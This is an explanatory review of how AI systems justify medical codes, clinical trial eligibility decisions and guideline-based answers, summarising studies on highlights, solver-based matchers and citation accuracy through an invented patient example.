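Many codes in the original data also lack support in the available text. Cheng and colleagues' inpatient coders confirmed only 45% of the codes the hospital had assigned. Operative notes were missing for more than a third of the stays, and coding standards had probably changed. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to search discharge summaries from the newer MIMIC-IV for evidence, and it found none for 20.6% of the assigned codes. The hospital's coders had seen the full chart, while the public release contains mainly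 the summary. A model trained on these summaries and codes learns to predict some codes from text that does not support them, so even a faithful highlight may point to words that an auditor would not accept as evidence.

### Highlights without marked evidence

Marking evidence by hand is expensive, and Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, looked for a way to avoid it. They trained coding models to be less sensitive to small disturbances in the input, which made the explanations more plausible. They also introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies each token's attention weight by its Input×Gradient score:

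AttInGradᵢ = αᵢ × ‖**x**ᵢ ⊙ ∂*f*/∂**x**ᵢ‖

A token gets a high score only if the model both gives it weight and is sensitive to it. Edin and colleagues report that combining these two measures produced explanations at least as good as those of a model trained on human-annotated evidence. But Beckh and colleagues point out that the method still used annotated evidence to set the score above which a token is highlighted. A hospital that adopts it would therefore need at least some annotated records.

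Beckh and colleagues examined the models more closely on 61 discharge summaries from MDACE. They considered F1 too abstract for people who work with codes, and sorted the explanations into five groups instead:

- empty: no token scored above the cut-off;
- exact match: the model and the coder marked the same text;
- proximate match: the model found part of every span that the coder marked, and its extra tokens were no more than ten tokens away;
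- partial match: the model missed at least one span completely, or marked something further away;
- no match: the two had no tokens in common.

The proximate group reflects how a coder might use a highlight, since a highlight near the right phrase can still direct her to it. For the best model trained on marked evidence, about 80% of explanations contained at least one correct token, though far fewer matched exactly. Two of the researchers read the explanations with no match and judged that about half had the same meaning as the coder's evidence, usually because the model had highlighted the same condition elsewhere. They had only basic medical knowledge and ignored the context, so their estimate is rough.

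The 80% also covers codes that a user would never have seen. The researchers asked the model to explain the correct code in all 586 test cases, although it had predicted that code in only 374. They could not score its explanations of wrongly added codes, because no coder had marked evidence for them. Those explanations matter most in Mr K.'s case, where the coder has to notice that "?early heart failure" does not support the suggested code. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many wrongly added codes they leave out.

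They also recommend that hospitals pay for marked evidence if they need exact matches. Hospitals that only want to direct the coder's attention may not have to. They say software should highlight whole words, because the models work with fragments and may mark "pirin" in "aspirin". It may also need to remove repeats, since one model marked "hypertension" in four places. Capital letters also caused problems. The software broke "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", a raised level of bile pigment in the blood, into nine pieces, and the two models that Beckh and colleagues compared missed the relevant ones.

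The models also marked drugs as evidence for diseases, such as the antiviral acyclovir for shingles. The drug names probably did influence which codes the models chose. A coder can treat a drug as a hint to look for the diagnosis, but she cannot assign the code from the drug alone, just as she cannot code diabetes because Mr K. used to take metformin.

### Language models that cite their evidence

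A generative language model can quote the text that supports a code. Yang and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-4, which is now long out of date. In one version GPT-4 read the whole document, and in another it read one segment at a time. They also built a two-stage system, LLM-codex, in which GPT-4 proposed codes and supporting sentences and a smaller model checked them. They compared the results with MDACE's professional-fee evidence, using 172 pairs of sentences and codes.

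| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffectiveCAN, trained on marked evidence | 0.408 | 0.806 | 0.542 |
| GPT-4, by segments | 0.066 | 0.944 | 0.123 |
| GPT-4, whole document | 0.596 | 0.778 | 0.675 |
| LLM-codex | 0.608 | 0.861 | 0.713 |

GPT-4 by segments had the highest recall because it cited so much. Its precision was 0.066, so only about one in 15 of its citations was correct, compared with two in five for EffectiveCAN. If a record has 15 codes with one supporting sentence each, the coder would have to read more than 200 citations to find them. She might as well read the whole note, which contains all the supporting sentences. A long list also makes it easier to accept a wrong code, because among 15 sentences one will often seem relevant. If she passes the whole list to an auditor, he has to find the support himself.

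High recall is still useful as a first step. LLM-codex started with GPT-4's over-inclusive proposals and used the second model to remove most of the errors. But it returned only one sentence per code, and Yang and colleagues got better results with GPT-4 by segments for finding all the evidence.

Li and colleagues compared quotations from a newer model, Google's Gemini 2 Flash, with attention as evidence for medical codes. Medical professionals marked evidence in 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, averaging 36 spans per summary. The researchers gave Gemini one code at a time and asked it for the supporting text. When scored without regard to position, its quotations reached a token F1 of 37.3%, while attention reached at most 8.8%.

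Length explains part of this gap. The professionals marked roughly 13 tokens per code, so a method that returns 200 tokens per code can hardly score above 12%, even if it includes all 13. But length does not explain all of it, because PLM-ICD's attention still scored only 12.2% with 50 tokens in a separate test on the 50 most common codes.

Gemini improved further when the researchers showed it a few human examples. For high blood pressure, its F1 for tokens in the exact position rose from 27.0% to 53.8%. Its quotations do not explain any coding model's output, because the researchers gave Gemini the code and it only had to find support for it. A coder may not mind, since auditors want to see documentation and don't care how the software worked. But as with ChatGPT's reasons for extracted facts, the test covered only correct codes, so it does not show how often Gemini would find a convincing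 quotation for a wrong one.

Li and colleagues also used Gemini's quotations to train a smaller model to mark evidence and assign codes in one step. On exact spans, it agreed with the professionals more than Gemini did, with an F1 of 26.5% against 18.2%. But it coded less accurately than a comparable PLM-ICD model, with an average F1 per code of 53.5% against 61.1%, so a department that chose it for its evidence would have to correct more codes.

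Zhang and colleagues improved both the codes a model assigns and the evidence it gives for them. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter language model, small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, on 200,000 short phrases paired with codes. Another model had extracted many of the phrases from hospital records and written others for rare codes. The researchers then trained the small model on 248 complete documents to write down each piece of evidence before the code, mixing in the short phrases to preserve what it had learned from them.

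Its coding F1 on MDACE was 57.2%, compared with 54.8% for PLM-ICD. On ACI, a set of outpatient notes, it scored 67.3%, compared with 62.0% for the best system built on GPT-5. The evidence was easy to trace because 98.9% of the quotations appeared word for word in the source. About three quarters overlapped with a span that a coder had marked, and 54.2% overlapped substantially. Adding the short phrases to the training had raised the share with any overlap from 67.1% to 74.5%.

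The remaining quotations contained small changes, such as "emia" for "anemia" or "ventricular fibrillation" where the note had "vfib". String matching would reject both, although the second keeps the note's meaning. Software could show the coder the closest passage instead of discarding the code.

Some apparent coding errors were probably gaps in the reference answers. One patient had sprained her wrist by hitting a pole while playing tennis. The model coded the sprain, the collision and the sport, but the reference listed only the sprain, so the other two counted as mistakes. Precision on MDACE was 57.3%, so more than four in ten suggested codes were not in the reference. A coder would still have to check every suggestion, and would need evidence for the wrong ones as much as the right ones.

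### Whether highlights help coders

Agreement with marked evidence does not show that highlights improve a coder's work. Cheng and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Beckh and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all scored the evidence itself, but none measured whether it made coders faster or more accurate. Li and colleagues mention a 2024 article on collaboration between coders and AI, in which Gao and colleagues used heat maps to help coders follow the model's inferences. Beckh and colleagues assume that a highlight near the right passage is often enough to guide a coder, but warn that explanations can lead people to trust a system too much.

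A hospital could test this by having its own coders work through similar records, some with suggested codes alone and others with the supporting text also highlighted. The suggestions should include plausible errors, such as heart failure for Mr K., because highlights that save time on correct codes may also make wrong ones easier to accept. The hospital should also count the codes that coders miss, because a coder who moves from one highlight to the next may never read about a condition the model did not suggest.

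## Matching patients to trial and cohort criteria

Suppose a diabetes trial requires an eGFR of at least 30 and excludes anyone with heart failure. Mr K.'s note gives an eGFR of 28, and quoting that result is enough to show that he fails the kidney criterion. Quoting the note can't settle the heart failure criterion, because his doctor only suspects the condition and the BNP result is still pending.

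A trial screener who sees "not eligible" beside the sentence about a patient's eGFR still doesn't know what to do next. Kidney function can change, so a new blood test might put the patient above the cutoff of 30. Whether that would be enough depends on how the system treated heart failure, which the record doesn't mention. If the system counted it as absent, a better eGFR would make the patient eligible, but if it counted it as present, a doctor would also have to rule it out. The screener therefore needs a verdict on each criterion, the assumptions used to fill gaps in the record, and the change that would reverse the decision.

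Researchers apply similar criteria when they select a cohort, or group of patients to study, from existing records. They may have no screening visit to fill gaps in those records, so assumptions about the missing information can determine who is included.

### One criterion at a time

*Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces TrialGPT, which searches for suitable trials, checks the patient against each criterion and ranks the results. For every criterion, GPT-4 writes an explanation, cites the relevant sentences in the patient's note by number and then chooses a label. The labels for an inclusion criterion are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable", and exclusion criteria have a matching set. Mr K. should get "not included" for his eGFR and "not enough information" for heart failure.

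Three physicians checked TrialGPT's output for 1,015 patient-criterion pairs. They judged 87.8% of the explanations correct, about 10% partly correct and under 3% incorrect. Of the sentences TrialGPT cited, 90.1% were relevant, and it found 87.9% of the relevant ones. Its labels were right 87.3% of the time, while the individual physicians scored between 88.7% and 90.0% against their consensus. It was weaker on exclusion criteria, where it tended to confuse "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable". For example, it could label Mr K. "not excluded" for heart failure when nobody yet knows whether he has it.

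A ranked list of trials does not show whether a patient met a criterion or the note didn't mention it. *Recommending Clinical Trials for Online Patient Cases using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ran TrialGPT with GPT-4o and kept the ten highest-ranked trials for each patient. The ranking combines the criterion labels with overall scores that the model assigns, so a reader can't work out the labels from a trial's position.

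Jin and colleagues also measured how TrialGPT affected screening. Two doctors assessed six partly invented patients for six cancer trials, and for each of the 36 patient-trial pairs, one doctor saw TrialGPT's output and the other did not. Screening took 42.6% less time with the output. Accuracy was 97.2% with it and 91.7% without it, but the difference between one error and three is too small to mean much.

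In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (2024), Wornow, Lozano and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the records of diabetic patients against 13 inclusion criteria. The model gave a rationale and then answered "MET" or "NOT MET". The prompt told it to answer "NOT MET" if the record did not contain enough information.

That instruction makes the result depend on how a trial words its criteria. If the trial lists "no heart failure" as a requirement, Mr K. gets "NOT MET", as if he had the disease. If it lists "heart failure" as an exclusion, the same label means he is not excluded. The label doesn't show in either case that a test result is missing.

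Two clinicians compared 486 of the rationales with the records. When GPT-4's decision was right, 89% of its rationales were fully correct and 3% were incorrect. When the decision was wrong, 67% were still fully correct and 25% were incorrect. If 90% of all decisions are right, these rates imply that a decision with a fully correct rationale has about a 92% chance of being right, and one with an incorrect rationale has about a 52% chance. A screener therefore learns a good deal from finding a mistake in the rationale but very little from finding none.

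Some of the decisions marked wrong may have been defensible, since the two experts who labelled the benchmark agreed only moderately. But the clinicians found that GPT-4 often used outdated medication and laboratory data. For example, if it used an eGFR of 45 from an old letter, it would pass Mr K. on the kidney criterion.

### Leaving the decision to a solver

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a matcher in which language models read the text and write up the result but do not decide who is eligible. A solver does that. Solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true together. For Mr K., VERDICT would work like this:

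1. A language model translates the trial's criteria into a formula: eGFR ≥ 30 and not heart failure. Each condition keeps a link to the text it came from.
2. A language model searches the record for the value of each condition. VERDICT marks the value as *observed* if the record settles it, *imputed* if a written policy supplies a default, and *unresolved* if neither does. The eGFR of 28 is observed. Heart failure is unresolved, unless a policy covers it.
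3. The solver combines the formula with the observed and imputed values. An eGFR cannot be both 28 and at least 30, so Mr K. is ineligible. If the solver had found no contradiction, he would have been eligible.
4. An optimiser keeps the trial's formula fixed and changes as few of the patient's values as it can to satisfy it. Here it has to change only the eGFR. It also gives each unresolved condition a value that fits the formula, and VERDICT records these values as assumptions. For Mr K., the assumption is that he does not have heart failure.
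5. If the patient is eligible, the optimiser looks instead for the smallest change, to a value or an assumption, that would make him ineligible. VERDICT calls the conditions that would reverse a decision *pivotal*.
6. A language model describes the result. It reports the threshold, "at least 30", because the particular number that the optimiser picked is arbitrary.

The policy for missing information can change both the decision and the advice that follows from it.

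| Heart failure | Decision with an eGFR of 28 | Decision with an eGFR of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | Ineligible until the eGFR reaches 30 | Eligible, assuming no heart failure |
| Imputed as absent | Ineligible until the eGFR reaches 30 | Eligible, with a default value on display |
| Imputed as present | Ineligible until the eGFR reaches 30 and a doctor rules out heart failure | Ineligible until a doctor rules out heart failure |

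VERDICT has only one value for "unknown", so it cannot distinguish a suspected disease from one that the record never mentions. A hospital might reasonably assume by default that patients do not have diseases missing from their records. That default could turn Mr K.'s "?early heart failure" into "no heart failure". The screener needs to see the default next to the doctor's words to notice the problem.

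The written explanation can also leave out unresolved criteria when a patient is ineligible, because it describes only the assumptions behind eligible decisions and the pivotal conditions behind ineligible ones. If Mr K.'s eGFR were 28, his screener would read that his kidney function has to improve, but she might learn that heart failure is still unresolved only from the "deferred" label on that criterion. She could arrange a second blood test for a patient whom the BNP result is about to exclude.

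Solvers can also mishandle missing information, because they look for any values that satisfy the formula, so a blank counts in the patient's favour. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial for people who spend most of the day in a bed or chair. A man's note records that he walks independently and shops for groceries, but gives no score on the scale the trial uses. Without a score, the solver finds no contradiction and may accept him. The paper's system therefore has a language model infer such missing facts from the note before the solver runs.

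Researchers tested the system, which combines inference with a solver, using three models and the 2023 patients of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference. On average, models that decided directly found 91% of the eligible patients but correctly rejected only 25% of the ineligible ones. The system scored about 76% on both measures. If 50 of 1,000 patients were eligible, the system would shorten the screener's list from about 762 names to 268, but the list would include about 38 of the eligible patients instead of 46. The solver accounted for most of the improvement. On the 2021 patients, adding the inferred facts lowered accuracy slightly, from 70.3% to 69.1%. A screener would also need to see which facts were inferred, since the model could infer heart failure from Mr K.'s breathlessness.

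### Whether the stated change reverses the decision

Suppose the screener tells Mr K. that his eGFR is the only obstacle. He has another test, the result is 34, and the system rejects him again. The explanation she passed on was wrong or incomplete.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* calls a system self-faithful if changing the conditions it names as pivotal also changes its decision. To measure this, researchers edit each record so that those conditions no longer hold, and run the system again:

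pivotal flip rate = number of cases in which the decision changes / number of cases with a valid edited record

The measure compares the system only with itself, so it needs no expert labels but does not measure accuracy. A matcher that misread the kidney threshold as 60 would still score perfectly if it applied that threshold every time.

The researchers tested only patients whom the systems had rejected. GPT-5 edited each patient's record to remove the system's stated reasons for rejection, and a separate GPT-5 check discarded edits that failed to remove them or that created new obstacles to eligibility. A clinician then reviewed 15 to 18 edited records per system, and the researchers adjusted the rates for the share of valid edits. For comparison, VERDICT's developers also wrote two matchers, LLMMatch, which decides from a single prompt, and one that reasons step by step through every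 criterion. The same kind of edit can test a model's free-text reasoning on other tasks.

| System, using GPT-4.1 | Pivotal flip rate | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| Step-by-step matcher | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| TrialGPT | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| LLMMatch, asked to list the changes needed | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| LLMMatch | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| Matcher of Wornow and colleagues | 26.6% | 24.1% |

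Asking LLMMatch directly what would have to change helped only a little. The lowest score may be partly due to the test, which used a modified prompt and edited only criteria that the record contradicted. If the matcher had also rejected the patient over missing information, these edits would not have addressed that.

VERDICT's rate is 100% by construction when someone changes the values in its formula directly. In this test, it had to read each edited record from scratch, and it changed its decision in 327 of 388 cases (84%). Its lead is less certain than the table suggests. The clinician accepted only 7 of the 15 edited records reviewed for VERDICT (47%), compared with 76% to 89% for the other systems. The 95% confidence interval for VERDICT's adjusted rate, 56% to 95%, also contains the step-by-step matcher's entire interval, 65% to 82%.

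### Accuracy and missing information

The developers compared eligibility decisions on two sets of invented patients paired with real trials. One set has 552 pairs derived from a 2016 collection from the information retrieval group SIGIR, and the other has 363 pairs from TREC 2021. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Patients and model | VERDICT | Best matcher without a solver | Another solver-based matcher |
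|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR, GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 88.4% | not tested |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o | 83.6% | 80.6% | not tested |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o-mini | 75.4% | 69.1% | not tested |
| TREC, GPT-5-mini | 82.8% | 77.6% | 70.0% |
| TREC, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| TREC, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 66.3% | 47.0% |

VERDICT scored highest with all six models, so its formal representation did not reduce accuracy. But on each set, its lead over the matchers without a solver was smallest with the model that gave it its best score. Newer models might narrow the gap further. The other solver-based matcher did no better than the best text-based one in any of the three tests, which suggests that a solver alone is not enough.

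The researchers labeled the SIGIR pairs for eligibility by having GPT-5 judge each one under five different prompts and taking the majority verdict. They did this because the original collection recorded whether assessors would refer a patient to a trial, which is not the same as eligibility. A clinician then judged 32 pairs, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, and differed from the GPT-5 panel on 15. After reading the panel's reasoning, the clinician changed four of those verdicts to match it, kept one and called ten ambiguous. Most of the ambiguous cases depended on whether to count missing information against the patient or leave it to be checked at the screening visit.

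Most of VERDICT's apparent errors on the TREC patients also involved missing information. With GPT-5-mini, its results differed from the official labels on 59 pairs, 31 of them because it and the assessors had treated missing information differently.

Two matchers reached opposite verdicts on one of the SIGIR patients because they treated missing evidence differently. He was 65 and had sudden breathlessness and chest pain after a hip replacement, which suggested a blood clot in the lung. The trial required a scan confirming the clot and several other test results, none of which were in his record. Wornow and colleagues' matcher rejected him for lack of evidence. VERDICT called him eligible, but the only inclusion criterion it could verify was that he was an adult, so it listed 12 items to confirm at the visit. The panel also labeled him eligible, but a screener learns more from the list of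 missing items than from either verdict.

A hospital may want to set its own policy for handling missing patient information. VERDICT's developers wrote such a policy and measured how often LLMMatch and the matcher of Wornow and colleagues reached the decision it required. The two systems did so in 63% to 70% of cases without the policy and in 65% to 68% with it in the prompt. Agreement was still only 71% to 81% when software selected the rule for each missing condition and a model filled in the resulting value. VERDICT follows the policy automatically once it has the right values, because its solver must apply every rule.

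But a system can apply a policy consistently and still treat patients unfairly. If it counts missing information against them, it will exclude people with sparse records more often, and the developers note that sparse records are more common among patients with interrupted care or poor insurance. Nobody is likely to notice these errors, because screeners review only the patients the system puts forward. When missing a suitable patient would do more harm than putting forward an unsuitable one, the developers recommend leaving undocumented criteria unresolved.

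### Which explanations a clinician preferred

In blinded comparisons, a clinician judged whether VERDICT's explanations were more useful than those of two other systems. Each comparison used only 16 pairs of patients and trials from the SIGIR set. The clinician preferred VERDICT to the matcher of Wornow and colleagues in 13 pairs and rated the other three as ties. Against LLMMatch, VERDICT won 11, tied two and lost three. The clinician also scored how well the explanations identified open questions and what would change the decision, giving VERDICT an average of 5.0 out of 5 and the matcher of Wornow and colleagues 3.1.

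The researchers chose the pairs so that VERDICT's decision matched the label in half of them. Across both comparisons, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in 11 of the 16 cases where the decision matched and in 13 of the 16 where it did not. The labels are imperfect and the numbers are small, but there is no sign that the clinician liked the explanations less when the decision was wrong. The clinician reviewers were coauthors and knew the study's aims. The study did not measure whether VERDICT helps screeners work faster or catch more errors.

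### What the solver guarantees

VERDICT's guarantee covers the step from the formula and the patient's values to the decision, but not the language model's reading of the text. If the trial excludes people with previous heart attacks and the model attributes the father's heart attack to Mr K., the pivotal condition will be a heart attack he never had.

VERDICT's developers used a separate language model to check the translation of 348 criteria from 40 trials. By that check, 94.3% were fully correct. The errors included lost negations and wrongly grouped conditions. In at least four trials, VERDICT also dropped part of a range, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". Translation errors changed 10 of the 363 TREC decisions. Real records would probably be harder to handle, because the invented ones were consistent and short (half of the SIGIR descriptions had 70 words or fewer).

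The developers worry that formal derivations look authoritative and may lead readers to check the underlying evidence less carefully. They recommend displaying the extracted evidence at least as prominently as the solver's output.

Pivotal conditions also carry a risk, because they show exactly what somebody would have to change in a record to get a patient into a trial. If a trial requires an eGFR of 30 and a patient's is 28, a team short of participants might repeat the test until the patient qualified. The developers suggest that hospitals log and review cases in which a pivotal value later changes.

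## Answers drawn from guidelines and medical literature

Mr K.'s doctor asks a system whether he can restart metformin. The answer depends on how a guideline applies to his kidney function, so his record alone is not enough. She needs to know which guideline the system used, who issued it and when, which passage the answer comes from, and whether that passage covers a patient like Mr K.

An invented diabetes guideline from 2026 contains these two recommendations:

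- Do not start metformin in adults with an eGFR below 30.
- In adults who already take metformin and have an eGFR of 30 to 44, consider halving the dose.

The system answers that Mr K. can restart metformin at half his old dose, and cites the second recommendation. That recommendation is real, accurately quoted, and about metformin and poor kidney function, but it covers people who still take the drug and whose eGFR is higher than Mr K.'s 28. The first recommendation applies to him, and it rules the drug out.

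*When fluency outpaces provenance* lists three questions to ask about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation and intended action. Most citation displays address only the first. Mr K.'s doctor could answer the other two by reading the whole recommendation, but not if the system showed her only "consider halving the dose".

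### From search to citation

Systems that answer from guidelines commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of texts and gives the results to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, developers most commonly divide the texts into chunks and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then retrieves the chunks closest in meaning to the question. A hospital can add a new guideline to the collection without retraining the model.

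Searching by meaning works less well than searching for matching words when finding citations, because passages about different drugs can have similar meanings. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared search methods on PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, using a small Llama 3 model. Citations found by meaning fully supported 65.9% of the model's statements, compared with 77.5% for citations found by matching words. For a claim about chlorotoxin, the search by meaning returned a document about a different toxin, calitoxin. A search about metformin could similarly return advice on another diabetes drug.

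Citations also differ in how precisely they point to the evidence. If the system names only a guideline or article, the doctor has to find the relevant part. A citation to a section leaves her less to read, and a verbatim quotation may leave her nothing to look up. But a quotation leaves out the surrounding text. If the system cited the whole section on metformin, Mr K.'s doctor would probably see both recommendations, whereas quoting only the second would hide the first. The best display for her is the quotation with a link that opens the guideline at that point.

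Some citations do not identify a document. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* examined the references that five systems gave in answers about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations, 34 mentioned a guideline in general terms, without the details needed to find it.

### Invented sources

A language model that cites from memory can make up its sources. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked five systems medical questions in January 2024. Only 40% to 70% of the web addresses given by the four systems without web search led to a working page. An internet archive had old copies of at most 6.5% of any model's dead addresses, so most of these pages had probably never existed.

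Later models still invented sources. In the hypospadias study, reviewers classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated, though they counted every article they could not retrieve. They verified all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 prompts, examined all 4,979 references it returned, and confirmed none as fabricated. Retrieval can therefore largely prevent invented sources, but Lotan and colleagues did not assess whether the references supported the answers.

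### Real sources that do not support the claim

Wu and colleagues built a system called SourceCheckup to test this. They started with 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page. After a tested model answered, GPT-4 split the answer into separate statements and checked each one against every source the model had cited. A statement passed if any of those sources supported it.

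Depending on the model, between about 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that no source supported. The version of GPT-4 that searched the web did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. These figures come from the 2024 preprint and describe models long since replaced. The test was also lenient, because it counted a statement as supported if any link in the answer supported it. A doctor who follows the link beside such a statement may find nothing relevant.

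MedCite tries to improve citations by searching twice. The model first writes an answer from retrieved articles, citing them as it goes. The software then searches PubMed again for each statement and adds what it finds to the citations. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the citations it added while writing fully supported 53.9% of its statements. With the second search, the share rose to 84.9%.

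But a search for citations after the model has answered can find support for a wrong answer too. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer questions from memory, then searched for citations. On PubMedQA, another set of questions based on research articles, it chose the right answer only 50.6% of the time, yet the citations fully supported 75.9% of its statements. A model can reach the wrong conclusion from individually well-supported statements. In Mr K.'s case, it might state that metformin lowers blood sugar and that doctors sometimes reduce the dose in kidney disease, cite sound articles for both, and conclude that he can restart it.

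The lowest results come from *VERICITE*, in which Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) had four language models answer 500 BioASQ questions from PubMed abstracts and checked each citation against the sentence it accompanied. When the models received three or five abstracts, only 27% to 41% of the citations supported their sentences, and the share fell further with more abstracts. Giving the models the articles that BioASQ's experts had chosen improved the answers but did little to improve the citations, so better search alone would not have fixed them.

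| Study | Models | Test of support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 with web search, January 2024 | Any source in the answer supports the statement | About 70% of statements |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) with two searches | The statement's citations together support all of it | 84.9% of statements |
| Ma and colleagues | Four language models | The cited abstract supports the sentence | 27–41% of citations |

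The three results are not directly comparable because the studies counted different things and used different judges. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4, which agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources. Ma and colleagues used a smaller model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Wang and colleagues tested several judges of both kinds against doctors, using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether a statement was fully supported, doctors agreed with one another at 0.83, the best model agreed with them at 0.62, and two specialised medical models reached only 0.26 and 0.18. Wang and colleagues did not test Ma and colleagues' model, but the choice of judge may explain some of the difference between the studies' results.

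A developer could have software remove any statement that fails the check. *VeriCite* (2025), a general-purpose system from another team, does this before it produces a final answer. In medicine, removing a statement can be dangerous. If an answer reads "Metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. Do not start it if the eGFR is below 30," and the second sentence has the wrong citation, deleting that sentence leaves Mr K.'s doctor with worse advice. Marking it as unsupported would be safer.

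### A quotation for every claim

Mr K.'s doctor could check an answer fastest if each claim came with the exact words that support it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether fourteen language models from six companies could provide those words. The sources were four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in all. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient.

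A DeepSeek model selected the relevant sections for each question, and all fourteen models received the same ones. The prompt asked for an answer of two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim. The answers then went through a series of checks:

1. A language model picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. Software checked that each claim had a citation.
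3. Software searched the cited section for the quotation, and allowed small differences such as capital letters.
4. A language model read the question, the claim and its verified quotations, and judged whether the quotations supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it.

The certified claim rate is the share of all claims that pass every check. The model claude-opus-5 made 658 claims and gave citations for 645 of them (98.0%). All 645 had at least one quotation that matched the guideline, but the quotations fully supported only 244 claims, so the certified claim rate was 37.1%. They partly supported another 399 and did not support the remaining two. The model made about three claims per answer, so a reader could confirm about one per answer from the quotations alone.

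Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence. It found passages for 316 of the partly supported claims, which raised the number of fully supported claims from 244 of 658 (37.1%) to 560 (85.1%). Most of claude-opus-5's claims therefore seem to have had a basis in the text it had read, but it quoted too little of that text. The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1% because software confirmed only that the extra passages were in the guideline, and no second judge checked that they supplied the missing support.

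| Model | Claims | With a verified quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported (certified claim rate) | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 568 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| claude-opus-5 | 658 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 570 | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

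The two lowest-ranked models often left out citations or misquoted the guideline, and only 69.0% of claude-haiku-4.5's quotations passed the software check. A hospital can detect those faults automatically, but it cannot use string matching to detect claude-opus-5's fault because all of that model's quotations were genuine.

gpt-5.4's quotations fully supported 76.9% of its cited claims, compared with 37.8% for claude-opus-5. Claim length explains a small part of this gap. Longer claims contain more details that need support, and over half of claude-opus-5's cited claims had at least 35 words. If its claims had been as short as gpt-5.4's, and it had kept its own success rate at each length, its quotations would have fully supported about 45% of them.

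The rates also depended on the prompt, which had asked for short quotations that could easily leave something out. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the quotations grew longer and claude-opus-5's certified claim rate rose to 54.0%. The rates for gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4 both rose to about 88%. Changing one instruction produced these large gains, so the original rates should not be read as fixed properties of the models. Even without the change, claude-opus-5 scored about 43% in each of two repeat runs.

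### How strict the judge was

Two of the paper's authors checked the judge by labelling 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing its verdicts. Their labels matched the judge's on 91% and 89% of the pairs. Both also labelled as fully supported all 30 pairs that the judge had put in that category. Of the 30 it had labelled partly supported, one author found full support in four and the other in five. The judge was therefore slightly stricter than they were. If it was equally strict with claude-opus-5, a human reader would have put that model's certified claim rate at about 46%, still far below the leaders.

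Using a different judge changed the percentages more than the models' ranking. With grok-4.3 as the judge, the share of cited claims that were fully supported fell from 79.0% to 65.9% for gpt-5-mini and from 37.8% to 29.6% for claude-opus-5. A hospital setting a minimum rate for a product would have to specify the judge as well as the percentage.

The questions were probably easier than real ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote each from a guideline passage that contained the answer, and the software that selected the sections found that passage about 92% of the time. Two clinical professionals reviewed 135 questions from an earlier version of the set. One approved them all, and the other suggested rewording five. Their review shows the questions were reasonable, but doctors also ask about patients whom no guideline describes. Zhang and colleagues call the test close to a best case.

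### What partial support means for the reader

In one partly supported claim, claude-opus-5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation gave the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. In another example, glm-5.2 recommended two statins at stated doses, but the sentence it quoted named both drugs without giving doses.

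The details that an answer adds to its quoted source may well be correct, but a reader who recognises most of a claim in the quotation may assume that the rest is there too. The detail missing from the quotation can be the only one the reader will act on. For example, a doctor who already knows that statins lower cholesterol may have asked about them because she needed the dose. Software could help by marking the words in the answer that no quotation supports, so that she knows what to look up.

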